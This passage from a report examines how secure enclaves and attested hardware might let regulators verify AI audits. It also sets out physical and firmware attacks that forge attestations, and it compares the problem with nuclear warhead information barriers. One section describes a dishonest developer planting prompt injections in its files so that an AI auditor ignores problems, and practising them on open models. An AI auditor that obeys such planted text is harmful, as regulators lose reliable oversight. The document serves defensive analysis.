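
- The build certificate contains H(S), H(C) and m_B, the measurement of the resulting program.
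- The audit certificate contains H(S), H(C), the settings of the audit and its verdict.

The developer's live server then attests to its own measurement m. The regulator accepts if both certificates contain the same H(S) and H(C) and m_B = m. This shows that the running program came from source code that received the stated verdict, although the regulator has seen neither the source nor the program. The build and audit tools must be open to inspection, because otherwise the regulator would be trusting a different secret program.

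Imamura has so far built a small part of this. The prototype runs a standard security scanner on a Python script in an Intel enclave and produces a signed audit certificate, but it doesn't connect that certificate to a build or a live service.

Developers could also abuse the scheme by running many audits and publishing only the favourable ones. If a test involves some randomness and an unsafe model passes it one time in five, a developer who runs it ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one genuine certificate of success. Imamura proposes that the relying party prescribe the audit's settings in advance. In this example, it would also have to limit the number of attempts or require to see every result, which would be possible if the enclave itself posted each run to a public log.

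### Putting an AI auditor in the enclave

Regulators have many important questions that no standard scanner can answer. For instance, checking whether a company's code implements its published safety procedure takes judgement. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026), of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes that an AI model in an enclave should read the private files and answer the verifier's questions with only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error".

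Before the audit begins, the prover hashes every file and gives the list of hashes to the auditor, so it can't change a file halfway through. The AI auditor can list files, read them and search them. Each request qᵢ and reply aᵢ goes into a running hash,

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ),

which fixes the order and content of everything the auditor saw. The prover countersigns each verdict. The verifier receives the signed answer, while the auditor's reasoning goes into a report that only the prover can decrypt, in case it needs the report in court.

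Each question has four possible answers, so an answer reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the answers in a 40-question session reveal at most 80 bits. A dishonest verifier could ask whether the first digit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on. One session is too short to extract a 256-bit key this way, but four could be enough, so the prover has to limit the total number of questions across all sessions. The time taken to reply could leak more information. Rowstron suggests making every reply take equally long but did not implement this.

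An easier attack is for a dishonest prover to plant instructions in its own files that tell the AI auditor to ignore problems (prompt injection). Rowstron concedes that the auditor has to read the files and may be fooled, and relies on the signed record to deter the attempt. But the prover keeps the detailed record, so the deterrent is weak unless a court or a contract can force the prover to disclose it.

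The forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* (2026) describes a similar system and points out that someone trying to cheat can download the same open model and practise on it until an injection works. It suggests choosing at random among several models when the audit starts, since an injection that works on one may fail on the others.

Rowstron tested the system on the public code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. Two of the questions were whether the code matched the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. With the right papers, five answers were unexpected, but Rowstron inspected them and judged them correct. With randomly chosen papers from other projects, every answer was no. Three other questions were about the code's quality and completeness, which don't depend on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers to them changed between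 the two runs. Rowstron attributes this to borderline cases, but a regulator would still be unwise to revoke a licence over one such answer.

The experiment tested the AI's judgement more than the secrecy of the files. Rowstron's computer only imitated an enclave, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview read the files over the internet. A small open model could run inside the enclave instead, but Rowstron expected it to perform considerably worse.

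### What each party has to believe

The score in the running example counts only if the developer (the prover), the regulator (the verifier) and the auditor all rely on the same few components, each for different reasons.

| Component | The developer must believe that | The regulator must believe that | The auditor must believe that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's keys | nobody can pose as the enclave and collect the weights | nobody can sign a score for a test that never ran | nobody can pose as the enclave and collect the questions |
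| Chip and firmware | they keep the weights from everyone outside the enclave | they measure the software correctly and prevent changes to the run | they keep the questions from the developer |
| Enclave software | it releases the score and nothing else | it hashes the model it actually tests and reports the true score | it runs the whole test and erases the questions afterwards |
| Audit code | it grades fairly | it measures what the rule is about | it contains no mistakes that the developer's model could exploit |
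| Host | it won't attack the chip physically to get the weights | it won't attack the chip physically to forge a report | it won't attack the chip physically to get the questions |

The table omits the host's software and the network because they are outside the trusted computing base. The host's honesty still matters because someone with physical access to the machine can defeat current chips cheaply. Imamura therefore recommends a neutral host.

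The parties can check only some of what they rely on. They can read the enclave software if it is public, and the regulator and the auditor can read the audit code. Nobody outside the chip vendor can check how the vendor guards its keys, and the lowest layers of firmware are closed source.

These assumptions seem reasonable for a company and a domestic auditor, who can both sue the vendor and probably already use its chips. Opinion is less settled for AI governance in general. Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that enclaves could be a robust way to monitor AI systems, but that it is unclear whether their security assumptions are acceptable.

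### Whether the code tests the right thing

Even if every belief in the table about keys, chips and hosts is true, somebody still has to judge whether the score means anything. In the Cambridge experiment, the compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on MMLU when answers that the grading program couldn't interpret counted as wrong, and 57.4% when they were left out. The hardware would sign either figure. A developer that needed 55% would fail under the first rule and pass under the second, and only someone who had read the grading code would know which rule was used. The regulator can read the code because it helps to choose the test, but members of the public see only a hash and have to trust the regulator's judgement.

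The choice of benchmark matters even more. Schnabl and colleagues list XSum among their safety benchmarks, but an attested score for summarising news articles is very weak evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

*Auditor in a box* addresses a related problem, which is how both sides can agree on the procedure. The developer and the auditor sign a "plan" that sets out each step, including any code and instructions to an AI model, and the enclave runs nothing else. The paper compares drafting the plan to negotiating a contract. A developer who is wrongly flagged can submit further evidence or propose another question, and the enclave evaluates either one under the same signed rules. The demonstration version lets anyone log in as both parties and see each side's data, so it can be used to try out the negotiation but is not yet a secure auditor.

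### Whether the audited model is the deployed one

An audit statement covers only the weights that the developer loaded for the audit. To extend the result to the public service, Schnabl and colleagues serve the model to users from another enclave. This enclave downloads the audit statement from the public log and includes it in its own attestation. When the developer loads the weights, the enclave hashes them and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the statement. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with a signed record linking the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. If the reply is harmful, the user can prove to the regulator that the audited model produced it.

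Imamura's open-source server program works as in the running example, adding a hash of the loaded weights to what the hardware signs.

Both methods would catch a developer that swaps in a cheaper model on an attested server, but they could still miss several differences between the tested and deployed models, including one caused by compression. When a model is too big for the audit enclave, Schnabl and colleagues allow the developer to have a compressed copy tested and then deploy the original. Another enclave makes the copy and certifies which original it came from, but the two can still behave differently. In the experiment, the less compressed model scored 58.9% on MMLU, 7.5 points above the copy in the enclave, although the settings differed in other ways too. In a test for dangerous abilities, this kind of error is unsafe because the deployed model may be more capable than the copy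 that passed.

A developer can also change the standing instructions that the model receives, remove a filter, or connect the model to new tools without changing the hash of the weights. To detect these changes, the regulator would have to require the attestation to cover those settings too.

Nobody has yet shown this kind of binding for a leading commercial model. The Cambridge enclave generates 1.84 tokens per second, so it would take several minutes to write a page. The Gemini pilot was fast enough but ran on one GPU, and the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next milestone. They describe no step that ties the tested weights to the Gemini service that customers use.

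Even a perfect binding covers only the servers that take part in it. A developer could run the audited model on attested machines for users who check and a different model elsewhere. *Auditor in a box* distinguishes a positive commitment, which is proof that a stated process is running, from a negative commitment, which is proof that nothing else is going on. An enclave provides the positive kind. For the negative kind, the post proposes that a human auditor get broad access to the developer's systems and return periodically to check that the approved process is still connected to the live service.

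## Where does trust in commercial secure hardware fail?

Chip vendors promise that a trusted execution environment will protect a program from almost everyone except whoever physically holds the machine. In an AI audit, that is often the developer whose claims the audit is meant to check.

Asad and colleagues write that users of AMD's SEV-SNP have to trust AMD's silicon, firmware and key management, and also trust whoever houses the running machine not to attack it physically, for example by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. In the cloud, the company that houses the machine usually also runs the hypervisor. AMD's design assumes that this company may attack through its software but won't open the server and attach equipment to it.

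A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company can reasonably assume that nobody will physically tamper with them, because the bank mostly fears hackers and dishonest administrators who work remotely. But when a regulator receives attestations from servers in the developer's own data centre, those attestations are sound only if the developer doesn't tamper with the hardware, and the regulator asked for them because it doesn't trust the developer.

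### What TEE.fail showed

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported in *TEE.fail* that they had built the equipment for a physical attack from secondhand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker they describe has physical access to a server and controls its operating system, as any self-hosting developer does.

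In the most serious result, the researchers obtained attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. With such a key, they could sign a report about any software on any computer, and a verifier would accept it as genuine. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted a secret key from a program running inside a protected virtual machine. They did not report obtaining AMD's attestation keys, which are held by a small separate processor inside the chip.

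The attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. A verifier relies on the processor's report to confirm that the GPU it has checked is attached to that processor. The researchers used a forged Intel report to present a different computer's GPU attestation as their own. Their software then passed Nvidia's checks while running without any protection.

A developer with such a key can sign an audit statement listing any program, model, test and result. The developer in the earlier example stood to save $20 million by swapping in a cheaper model, so $1,000 of equipment is no obstacle. If the regulator accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip, the developer also has to break only one machine, perhaps one bought for the purpose.

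A stolen key would also let the developer read the auditor's test questions. The developer's weights stay safe as long as the developer keeps control of the machine. If the regulator or the auditor hosts the test instead, the host might steal the weights.

Updates will not repair the chips already in use, because the weakness is in how the hardware encrypts memory. Intel's earlier design for PCs used stronger encryption but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. The server design supports 1 TB but has weaker encryption. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption engine through microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor.

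### Testing the vendors' reply

Intel's short announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. However, AMD has sometimes released updates against attacks it considered outside its threat model, such as the one described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

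The security expert Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical threats. Which view is right depends on who hosts the machine.

The vendors' reply holds up well if the cloud company is honest. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes the armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. An outsider would have to get equipment past them, install it on a running server and retrieve the data. An insider would probably need accomplices, any of whom might expose the attack. The company itself would risk its cloud business by cheating one customer.

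A developer that hosts its own servers faces none of these obstacles, since it employs the guards. Blockchain networks are the closest real test of this case, because some let strangers contribute machines based on attestation alone. After the 2025 attacks, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already screened its operators in some other way or began to. These networks had money at stake and knew the technology well, so their use of screening is good evidence that attestation from an untrusted host is not enough.

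A cloud host that owns a stake in the developer is only partly independent, because it has a reason to want the developer to pass the evaluation. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the developer and the host, so the evaluators also had to trust Google not to attack the hardware.

### An AMD root secret extracted by software alone

The vendors' reply does not cover every attack. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP chips (Milan) without touching the hardware. Their attacker controls the host's software and can change its firmware, and SEV-SNP is meant to withstand this kind of attacker.

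The root secret matters because AMD uses it to stop a host from running old, vulnerable firmware and passing it off as new. Let s be the root secret, H a hash function and v the firmware's version number, from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip's start-up code gives the firmware only the value

kᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(s),

which is s hashed 255 − v times, and the signing key derives from that value. Hashing kᵥ once more gives the value for version v − 1, so new firmware can work out the keys of older versions. Old firmware can't work out newer keys, because nobody can feasibly run the hash backwards. But anyone who has s can compute the value for every version, and can therefore sign a valid report that claims any firmware version at all.

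AMD's security bulletin *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first stage of the attack as a legacy problem that the company fixed in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. The second stage reaches the root secret. According to AMD's reply about this stage, which Shen and Qin reproduce, an internal expert saw no need to act because an attacker must first exploit the older flaw.

This answer is adequate for a customer whose host installs updates and never reverses them. But a hostile host can choose which firmware the chip runs. Once it has the root secret, it can send the regulator reports that appear to come from a fully updated machine. Later updates will not help, because the secret is fixed in the chip's fuses. The chip's previous owner could also have extracted the secret, so a cautious regulator should refuse attestations from any Milan chip that a suspect party has ever controlled.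 Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so their result is not evidence that AMD's newer chips have the same flaw.

### Why Nvidia's design is hard to assess

Large AI models run on GPUs, so an audit of a leading model must also rely on the GPU vendor. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) works out as much as possible about how Nvidia's H100 protects data. To do so, the GPU needs a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

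When the GPU starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware. Software in the virtual machine then checks the GPU's attestation report, and the two agree on keys to encrypt the data that passes between them. Access controls block the host from most of the GPU's memory, for example 90%, but the data in that memory is not encrypted. In its threat model, Nvidia treats opening the chip package and probing the connections inside as highly impractical. That assumption is fair if the attacker is a company trying to save money on an audit, but weaker if the attacker is a government with a semiconductor laboratory.

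The newer Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between GPUs, which is important for large models because they need many GPUs at once, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But the host still manages the switches that connect the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can verify the GPUs' security mode but cannot yet get attestation evidence for the switch-management program, its configuration or the routing tables. Encryption should limit what a misrouted message reveals, but a verifier still has to trust the host's claims about these parts of the system.

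Outsiders also can't examine most of the design. The only open-source component available to Gu and colleagues was the GPU's kernel module, which is part of its driver software. They filled in the rest from experiments, patents, presentations and what they label as speculation. According to Nvidia's patents, one processor inside the GPU generates the attestation report, but according to an Nvidia presentation, a different one does. Gu and colleagues could not establish which is correct.

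They point out that the difference does not affect the process from the user's perspective, which is true if the user trusts Nvidia. A party that does not trust Nvidia would want to know which processor can use the signing key, what else that processor can do, and whether the chip in its own data centre matches the description. Secure boot would not reassure that party, because it only confirms that the firmware came from Nvidia.

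A later conference version of the study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers reported their security findings to Nvidia, which can then fix the problems. That process works well for honest mistakes but does little to settle the dispute over the H20, because researchers who can see so little of a chip could easily miss a backdoor hidden by its maker.

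### Proving where the machine is

Ordinary attestation shows what a machine is running but not where it is. Since physical attacks require access to the machine, several groups have proposed adding evidence that it is somewhere a suspected attacker can't reach.

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) take this evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records which software a server has started. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own data centres. The verifier sends a nonce and receives a signed statement from the processor and another from the TPM. It checks that both contain the nonce and that their shared start-up measurements match. Without this comparison, a cheating operator could run the program in a basement and forward a TPM statement from an honest server in Google's cloud.

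The guarantee is stronger when the customer rents a whole physical server. The processor's report can then include a hash of the TPM's key, which ties the two statements to one machine. On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the TPM is a program the cloud company runs, so the verifier depends more on the company's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Intel processors in Google's cloud. AMD's chips currently lack the running measurements the method needs.

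The verifier has to trust the cloud company not to tamper with its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that this trust is reasonable because the company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue from an attack than it could gain. Their threat model excludes physical tampering by the cloud company, backdoors from the chip vendor and compromised supply chains.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies machines by the unique chip ID in every processor, without using a TPM. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing its chip ID. After checking the attestation as usual, the verifier checks the certificate and confirms that both contain the same ID. This adds about 5 milliseconds on an Intel machine. A report forged with a key stolen from another machine would fail, because it would carry that machine's ID. The organisation can also cancel a certificate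 itself, without waiting for the chip vendor to respond to a break-in.

Any organisation can issue these certificates, which makes the scheme easy to adopt but easy to misuse in an audit. If a developer certifies the servers in its own data centre, the certificate proves only that those machines are in a place where the developer can attack them. The certificate is useful to the regulator if it is signed by an organisation that the regulator trusts and that controls the building.

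Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own chips. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies an endorsement in which a machine's owner, or someone acting for it, confirms who owns the machine. It recommends short validity periods, but the default in Intel's tool is five years, so a server sold after one year could carry a valid endorsement for another four. Resetting the processor gives it a new identifier, which makes the old endorsement useless. A careful seller would do this before the sale, but a buyer who wanted to cheat would not do it afterwards.

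An alliance also called Proof of Cloud instead has its members inspect machines in person and record where each chip is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the project as being at an early stage. Only the human inspections were operating when the post appeared, and checking every processor by hand does not scale to a large data centre.

| Repair | Who vouches for the machine | What the verifier must newly believe |
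|---|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud (Rezabek and colleagues) | The cloud company | It won't tamper with its servers, and it certifies only TPMs in its own data centres |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | Its buildings are secure, and it cancels certificates for machines it sells or loses |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner or someone acting for it | The signer is honest, and the endorsement is still accurate |
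| Proof of Cloud alliance | Witnesses from member organisations | The witnesses are honest, and nobody has moved or altered the machine since their visit |

These repairs are useful for a domestic audit. A developer that rents servers from an unaffiliated cloud company can give its regulator good evidence that it has no physical access to them. To provide the same evidence, a developer with its own data centres would have to run the attested work on someone else's premises or let an outside body take custody of the machines.

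### When the adversary is a government

The repairs all add a signature from another organisation. That helps only if the adversary can't give orders to both that organisation and the chip vendor.

Suppose China wants to verify a claim by an American developer backed by the US government. The chip vendors AMD, Intel and Nvidia are American, as are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run the largest clouds. Say the chip vendor and the cloud company each have a 10% chance of falsifying their evidence. If they decide independently, the chance that both cheat is 1%. If a single government order would make both cheat, the chance stays at 10%, and requiring the cloud company's signature as well as the chip vendor's adds no protection.

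Verifiers accept a chip's key because the vendor has certified it, so a vendor under government orders could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist, without breaking any hardware. The vendor may also hold secrets from real chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of every processor they ship, but labels this speculative. A government with those keys and a cloud company's cooperation could read the data inside an enclave, which would expose the weights of a foreign developer that used an American cloud.

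The post's example of a legal tool is the national security letter, which the US government uses to demand records from a company while barring it from telling its customer. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The letters cover only limited records, such as billing details, so the government would need a broader power to obtain keys or compel a firmware change. China's government also has extensive power over Chinese chip makers and cloud companies, so American verifiers would have the same problem with Chinese hardware and cloud services.

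Dionna Glaze, an engineer quoted in the post who worked on this technology at Google, counters that confidential computing exists to make it technically too expensive for a cloud company to hand over customers' data under compulsion, and that a single whistleblower could destroy a multi-billion-dollar business. This argument is persuasive for ordinary demands about ordinary customers, but much less so for a state that sees a rival's AI models as a military threat. Reputation deters the cloud company because the company would bear the loss, but here the government would decide whether to cheat and would receive most of the benefit.

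Moving the servers to a neutral country would change who guards the building, but the processors would still come from a vendor that answers to one of the two governments.

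## Can rivals come to trust the same device?

Rival governments could stop depending on each other's chip vendors if they had a device they both trusted. Arms control researchers have been trying to build one since the late 1980s, for a much simpler job than checking AI systems. An inspector wants to know whether an object is a genuine nuclear warhead, and the country that owns it wants to keep its design secret.

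US agreements with the Soviet Union and Russia concentrated on missiles and bombers rather than the warheads themselves, as Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) recount in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. The last of these agreements, New START, expired in February 2026. To verify a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would need a way to tell a warhead from a dummy. They can do this by measuring radiation, because each type of weapon gives off a characteristic spectrum of gamma rays. But the spectrum also reveals what the weapon contains and how its parts are arranged, so the owner can't let the inspector see it.

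### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that takes the sensitive measurement, analyses it internally and displays only a pass or a fail. The country that owns the warhead (the host) is the prover, and the inspector is the verifier. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that each side has its own check to make on the device:

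- **Certification** is the host's check that the device cannot leak the measurement, even when it malfunctions.
- **Authentication** is the inspector's check that the result depends on the real measurement, and that the device has no hidden switch for producing a pass.

The two checks conflict. The surest way to authenticate a device is to take it apart after the inspection, when the host can no longer swap it for another. But by then the device has held secret data, and the host will not want to release it.

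The two sides also have to settle who supplies the device. Under earlier treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation equipment. For warheads, according to *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001), protecting classified information is the more important requirement, so the host has to provide the equipment. But the host "can design a machine that always gives you a green light", as Alexander Glaser points out in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). A regulator who relies on a monitor built by an AI developer has the same problem.

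The parties can define what counts as a pass in two ways. In the attribute approach, the device checks for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. In the template approach, it compares the object with a reference measurement of a warhead that the inspector has good reason to think is genuine, such as one picked at random from a deployed missile. Templates allow simpler detectors and measurements that take minutes instead of hours, but somebody has to store the template, which is secret.

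The regulator in the running example uses a kind of template, since it compares the deployed model with the one that passed the test. Its template is safe to share because it is a hash. Weapons inspectors cannot use a hash as their template because two measurements of the same warhead always differ slightly, and a slight difference produces a completely different hash.

### What the nuclear programmes built

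Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began developing one of the first barriers, CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), in the late 1980s. It used the attribute approach and ran custom software without a general-purpose operating system, which kept its trusted computing base small. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999) reports that CIVET checked warheads and warhead components in several exercises and demonstrations. The US energy and defence departments oversaw these tests, so they are better evidence of whether the device worked than of whether a rival would accept it.

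Sandia National Laboratories went further with the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which uses templates. A steel plate divides the machine in two. The "red" processor reads the detector and handles all secret data, while the "black" processor runs the operator's keypad and screen. The two communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Apart from a few exchanges before the measurement starts, they can send only whole-number codes that stand for fixed messages, so no single failure can put secret data on the screen.

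Sandia welded both processors into a stainless-steel case so that the inspector could detect tampering. Metal crystallises at random in a weld, so a ten-minute electromagnetic scan can confirm that the case is the same one as before and that nobody has drilled into it. The inspector also types in a number, and each processor returns a hash of its software combined with that number. Each hash must match the one from an identical machine whose software is known to be correct. The device signs its templates with a key derived from two random numbers, one from each party, so neither party can work out the key alone.

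These measures protect well against tampering after the device leaves the factory, but much less well against a host that rigged the processor beforehand. The processor computes the hash itself, so a rigged one could hash a clean copy of the software while running a different version. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation System* (2010), TRIS also left the component that sorted the detector's pulses outside the sealed case, and one logic chip contained data that the software check didn't cover.

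Sandia is still improving the design. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon et al., 2024) describes a version that puts the two sides in separate sealed cases and turns the circuit boards so that they are easier to inspect by X-ray. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack et al., 2024) proposes that the host supply the red side's hardware and the inspector supply the program that runs on it. Each party also brings its own black side. The host then knows that the hardware contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspector knows what the program is supposed to do. But the inspector still has to trust that the host's processor runs the program as written.

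The UK and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007, according to a working paper published by the United Nations (2010). This was the first such project to involve both a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. Norway could not be allowed to learn weapon secrets, so the teams practised on radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. They agreed on a design, and each country built a copy that showed a green light if the cobalt was present. A later device was meant to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the method on used reactor fuel.

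*The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* describes six inspection exercises used to study how people develop confidence. The participants came from universities in six countries, including Russia and the United States. Britain and Norway showed that two governments can design a barrier together and publish the plans, but they are NATO allies, so neither had much reason to fear that the other would sabotage it.

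None of these programmes solved the whole problem. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced a barrier that a host would allow to measure secret items and that also gave an inspector high confidence in the result. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues worked on adapting commercial equipment for such barriers, but still described the difficulty of building one that an inspector can authenticate as the crux of the verification challenge.

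### Making the device simple enough to check

Most of the earlier barriers were meant to be simple but ended up using commercial operating systems, proprietary circuits or chips that nobody could fully inspect. Kütt and Glaser therefore turned to 1970s technology and built a template device from an Apple IIe home computer. Its MOS 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors and is probably the best understood processor in the world. One project photographed the chip and drew its complete circuit, and another used the drawing to build a working replica from individual transistors.

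They give two reasons to trust such an old chip. It is too weak to do much in secret alongside its real job, and it is implausible that anyone designing a chip more than forty years ago put in a backdoor to defeat an inspection system that nobody had yet specified.

The device sorts about 262,000 gamma-ray detections into twelve energy ranges and compares them with the template. If Mᵢ is the count in range i and Tᵢ is the template's count, it computes

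χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

summed over the twelve ranges. A genuine item should give a low value, and the parties would negotiate the cut-off in advance. At the count rate expected in an inspection, a measurement takes two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine item and the same source with a little radioactive caesium added as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the values for the two were clearly separate.

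The argument from age depends on the chip being old. Factories still make the 6502, so a host could order a modified copy and install it in a vintage computer. In 2019 Kütt and Glaser planned to use a high-resolution X-ray microscope to compare chips with the known circuit, or to find a way to prove a component's age. The signal-processing board and the detector's power supply would also need checking.

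Kowitt and colleagues, at MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, removed the processor. Their barrier has no software and consists of about 500 ordinary components, each around a centimetre across. It measures neutrons instead of gamma rays. A machine fires a pulse of neutrons through the object, and the faster ones reach the detector first, so a neutron's arrival time depends on its energy. Uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium usable in weapons, absorbs neutrons strongly at one particular energy. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse, which corresponds to that energy, and separately counts those that arrive in a later period when uranium absorbs few. It discards all other signals before anyone can record them.

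The inspector sees only the two counts and the ratio between them. The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for a dummy made of depleted uranium. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a billion tests. The team also placed a foil in front of the enriched uranium, and the inspector would not know its thickness. Because the foil also affects the count, the inspector can compare two objects measured behind it but can't work out what either contains.

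The raw signal passes through just 15 of the 500 components, so the host can concentrate its certification on those. For the rest of the problem, Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply n copies of the instrument. The host takes apart n − 2 of them and uses the remaining two interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at

p = 2 / [n(n − 1)],

which is about 2.2% for ten copies. That is the chance that two altered copies happen to be the two that survive. A single altered copy may be enough to leak a secret, however, and it would survive with probability 2/n, or 20%. To bring that risk down to 2.2%, the inspector would have to supply 90 copies. This is affordable for a box of cheap components. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet worked out how to check the detector, the cables or the neutron generator.

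### Why nobody can show that a finished AI chip is clean

The nuclear devices are simple because their task is simple. A network monitor or an audit machine for AI must handle far more data. The compressed model in the Cambridge audit experiment, for example, took up about 4 billion bytes. A 6502 running at 1 MHz can read at most a million bytes a second, which is too slow to run the model at a useful speed. Reading the model once would take more than an hour, and hashing it would take much longer.

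An Nvidia H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502, and they are far too small for ordinary X-ray imaging to show. To check an H100, a laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. A clean result applies only to the destroyed chip, because the factory could have altered some chips and not others, and there is no practical way to compare two intact chips transistor by transistor.

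A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. Some add or reroute circuitry, which a careful laboratory might find by comparing photographs of the chip with the approved layout. Others change the dopants, the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. This can leave a transistor permanently on or off without changing its shape or wiring. Researchers have known about this method since at least 2013, when a conference paper on "stealthy dopant-level hardware trojans" appeared (cited in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026).

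A change this small can break an audit. Suppose a chip generates its signing key from 128 random bits, and altered transistors fix 96 of them. The key would still look random to its owner, but an attacker who knew the fixed bits would have only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) keys to try, which a modern computer can do easily. The attacker could then forge attestations without touching the machine.

Testing the finished chip doesn't solve the problem either. Manufacturers' tests show that a chip does what it should, but an inspector also has to know that it does nothing else. A Trojan could stay inactive until the chip receives a secret 64-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try every possible value.

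Automated tools can help find Trojans at the design stage. *SALTY* (2025) describes an AI system that looks for suspicious structures in circuits and found Trojans in benchmark circuits unlike any it had seen before. If a government can test its Trojan on the same software beforehand, a good benchmark score is weaker evidence that the software will catch it. No tool that examines only the design can find anything the factory adds later.

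The US military has a similar problem with the chips it buys. The Pentagon's "quantifiable assurance" strategy relies on data from commercial chipmakers' own processes, according to a congressional committee's 2022 description quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*. Such data may be enough for a customer whose suppliers mostly want to keep its business, but a rival government would have to assume that the chipmaker was willing to falsify it.

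### What inspecting a sample can find

Since imaging destroys a chip, inspectors can check only a sample. Suppose a factory delivers 10,000 AI chips, and the inspectors choose 100 at random to take apart. If the factory altered a fraction f of the chips, and the laboratory always recognises an altered chip, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − f)¹⁰⁰.

| Altered chips (out of 10,000) | Chance that a sample of 100 includes one |
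|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 99.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 64% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 10% |
| 1 | 1% |

Sampling therefore works well against a cheater who needs many altered chips. A state that wanted to train a large model in secret would probably need thousands of chips that under-report their work. Sampling is nearly useless when one altered chip is enough, for example to forge reports or leak a model's weights. The inspectors would have to destroy 9,900 of the 10,000 chips to have a 99% chance of finding a single altered one.

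The laboratory also might not recognise every altered chip. If 5% of the chips have altered dopants and the laboratory notices the change only one time in ten, the chance of detecting at least one falls from 99.4% to about 39%. Both figures hold only if the inspectors pick the sample after production and someone then guards the other 9,900 chips so that nobody can swap them.

### Layers of assurance

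In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) survey techniques for verifying how chips are made. They model threats from design through manufacturing and identify the attacks that would do the most damage. They find that no single technique gives sufficient protection and recommend combining several. The table shows why, using the main checks available to two rival states.

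| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing or proving the design | Backdoors in the declared circuit | Anything the factory changes |
| Testing finished chips | Faults that the tests happen to trigger | Trojans that wait for a secret signal |
| Taking a sample apart | Added or rerouted circuitry | Most dopant changes, and altered chips outside the sample |
| Watching production | Unauthorised steps and swapped wafers | Sabotage that looks like a normal machine setting |
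| Guarding chips after production | Later swaps and tampering | Anything already inside the chip |

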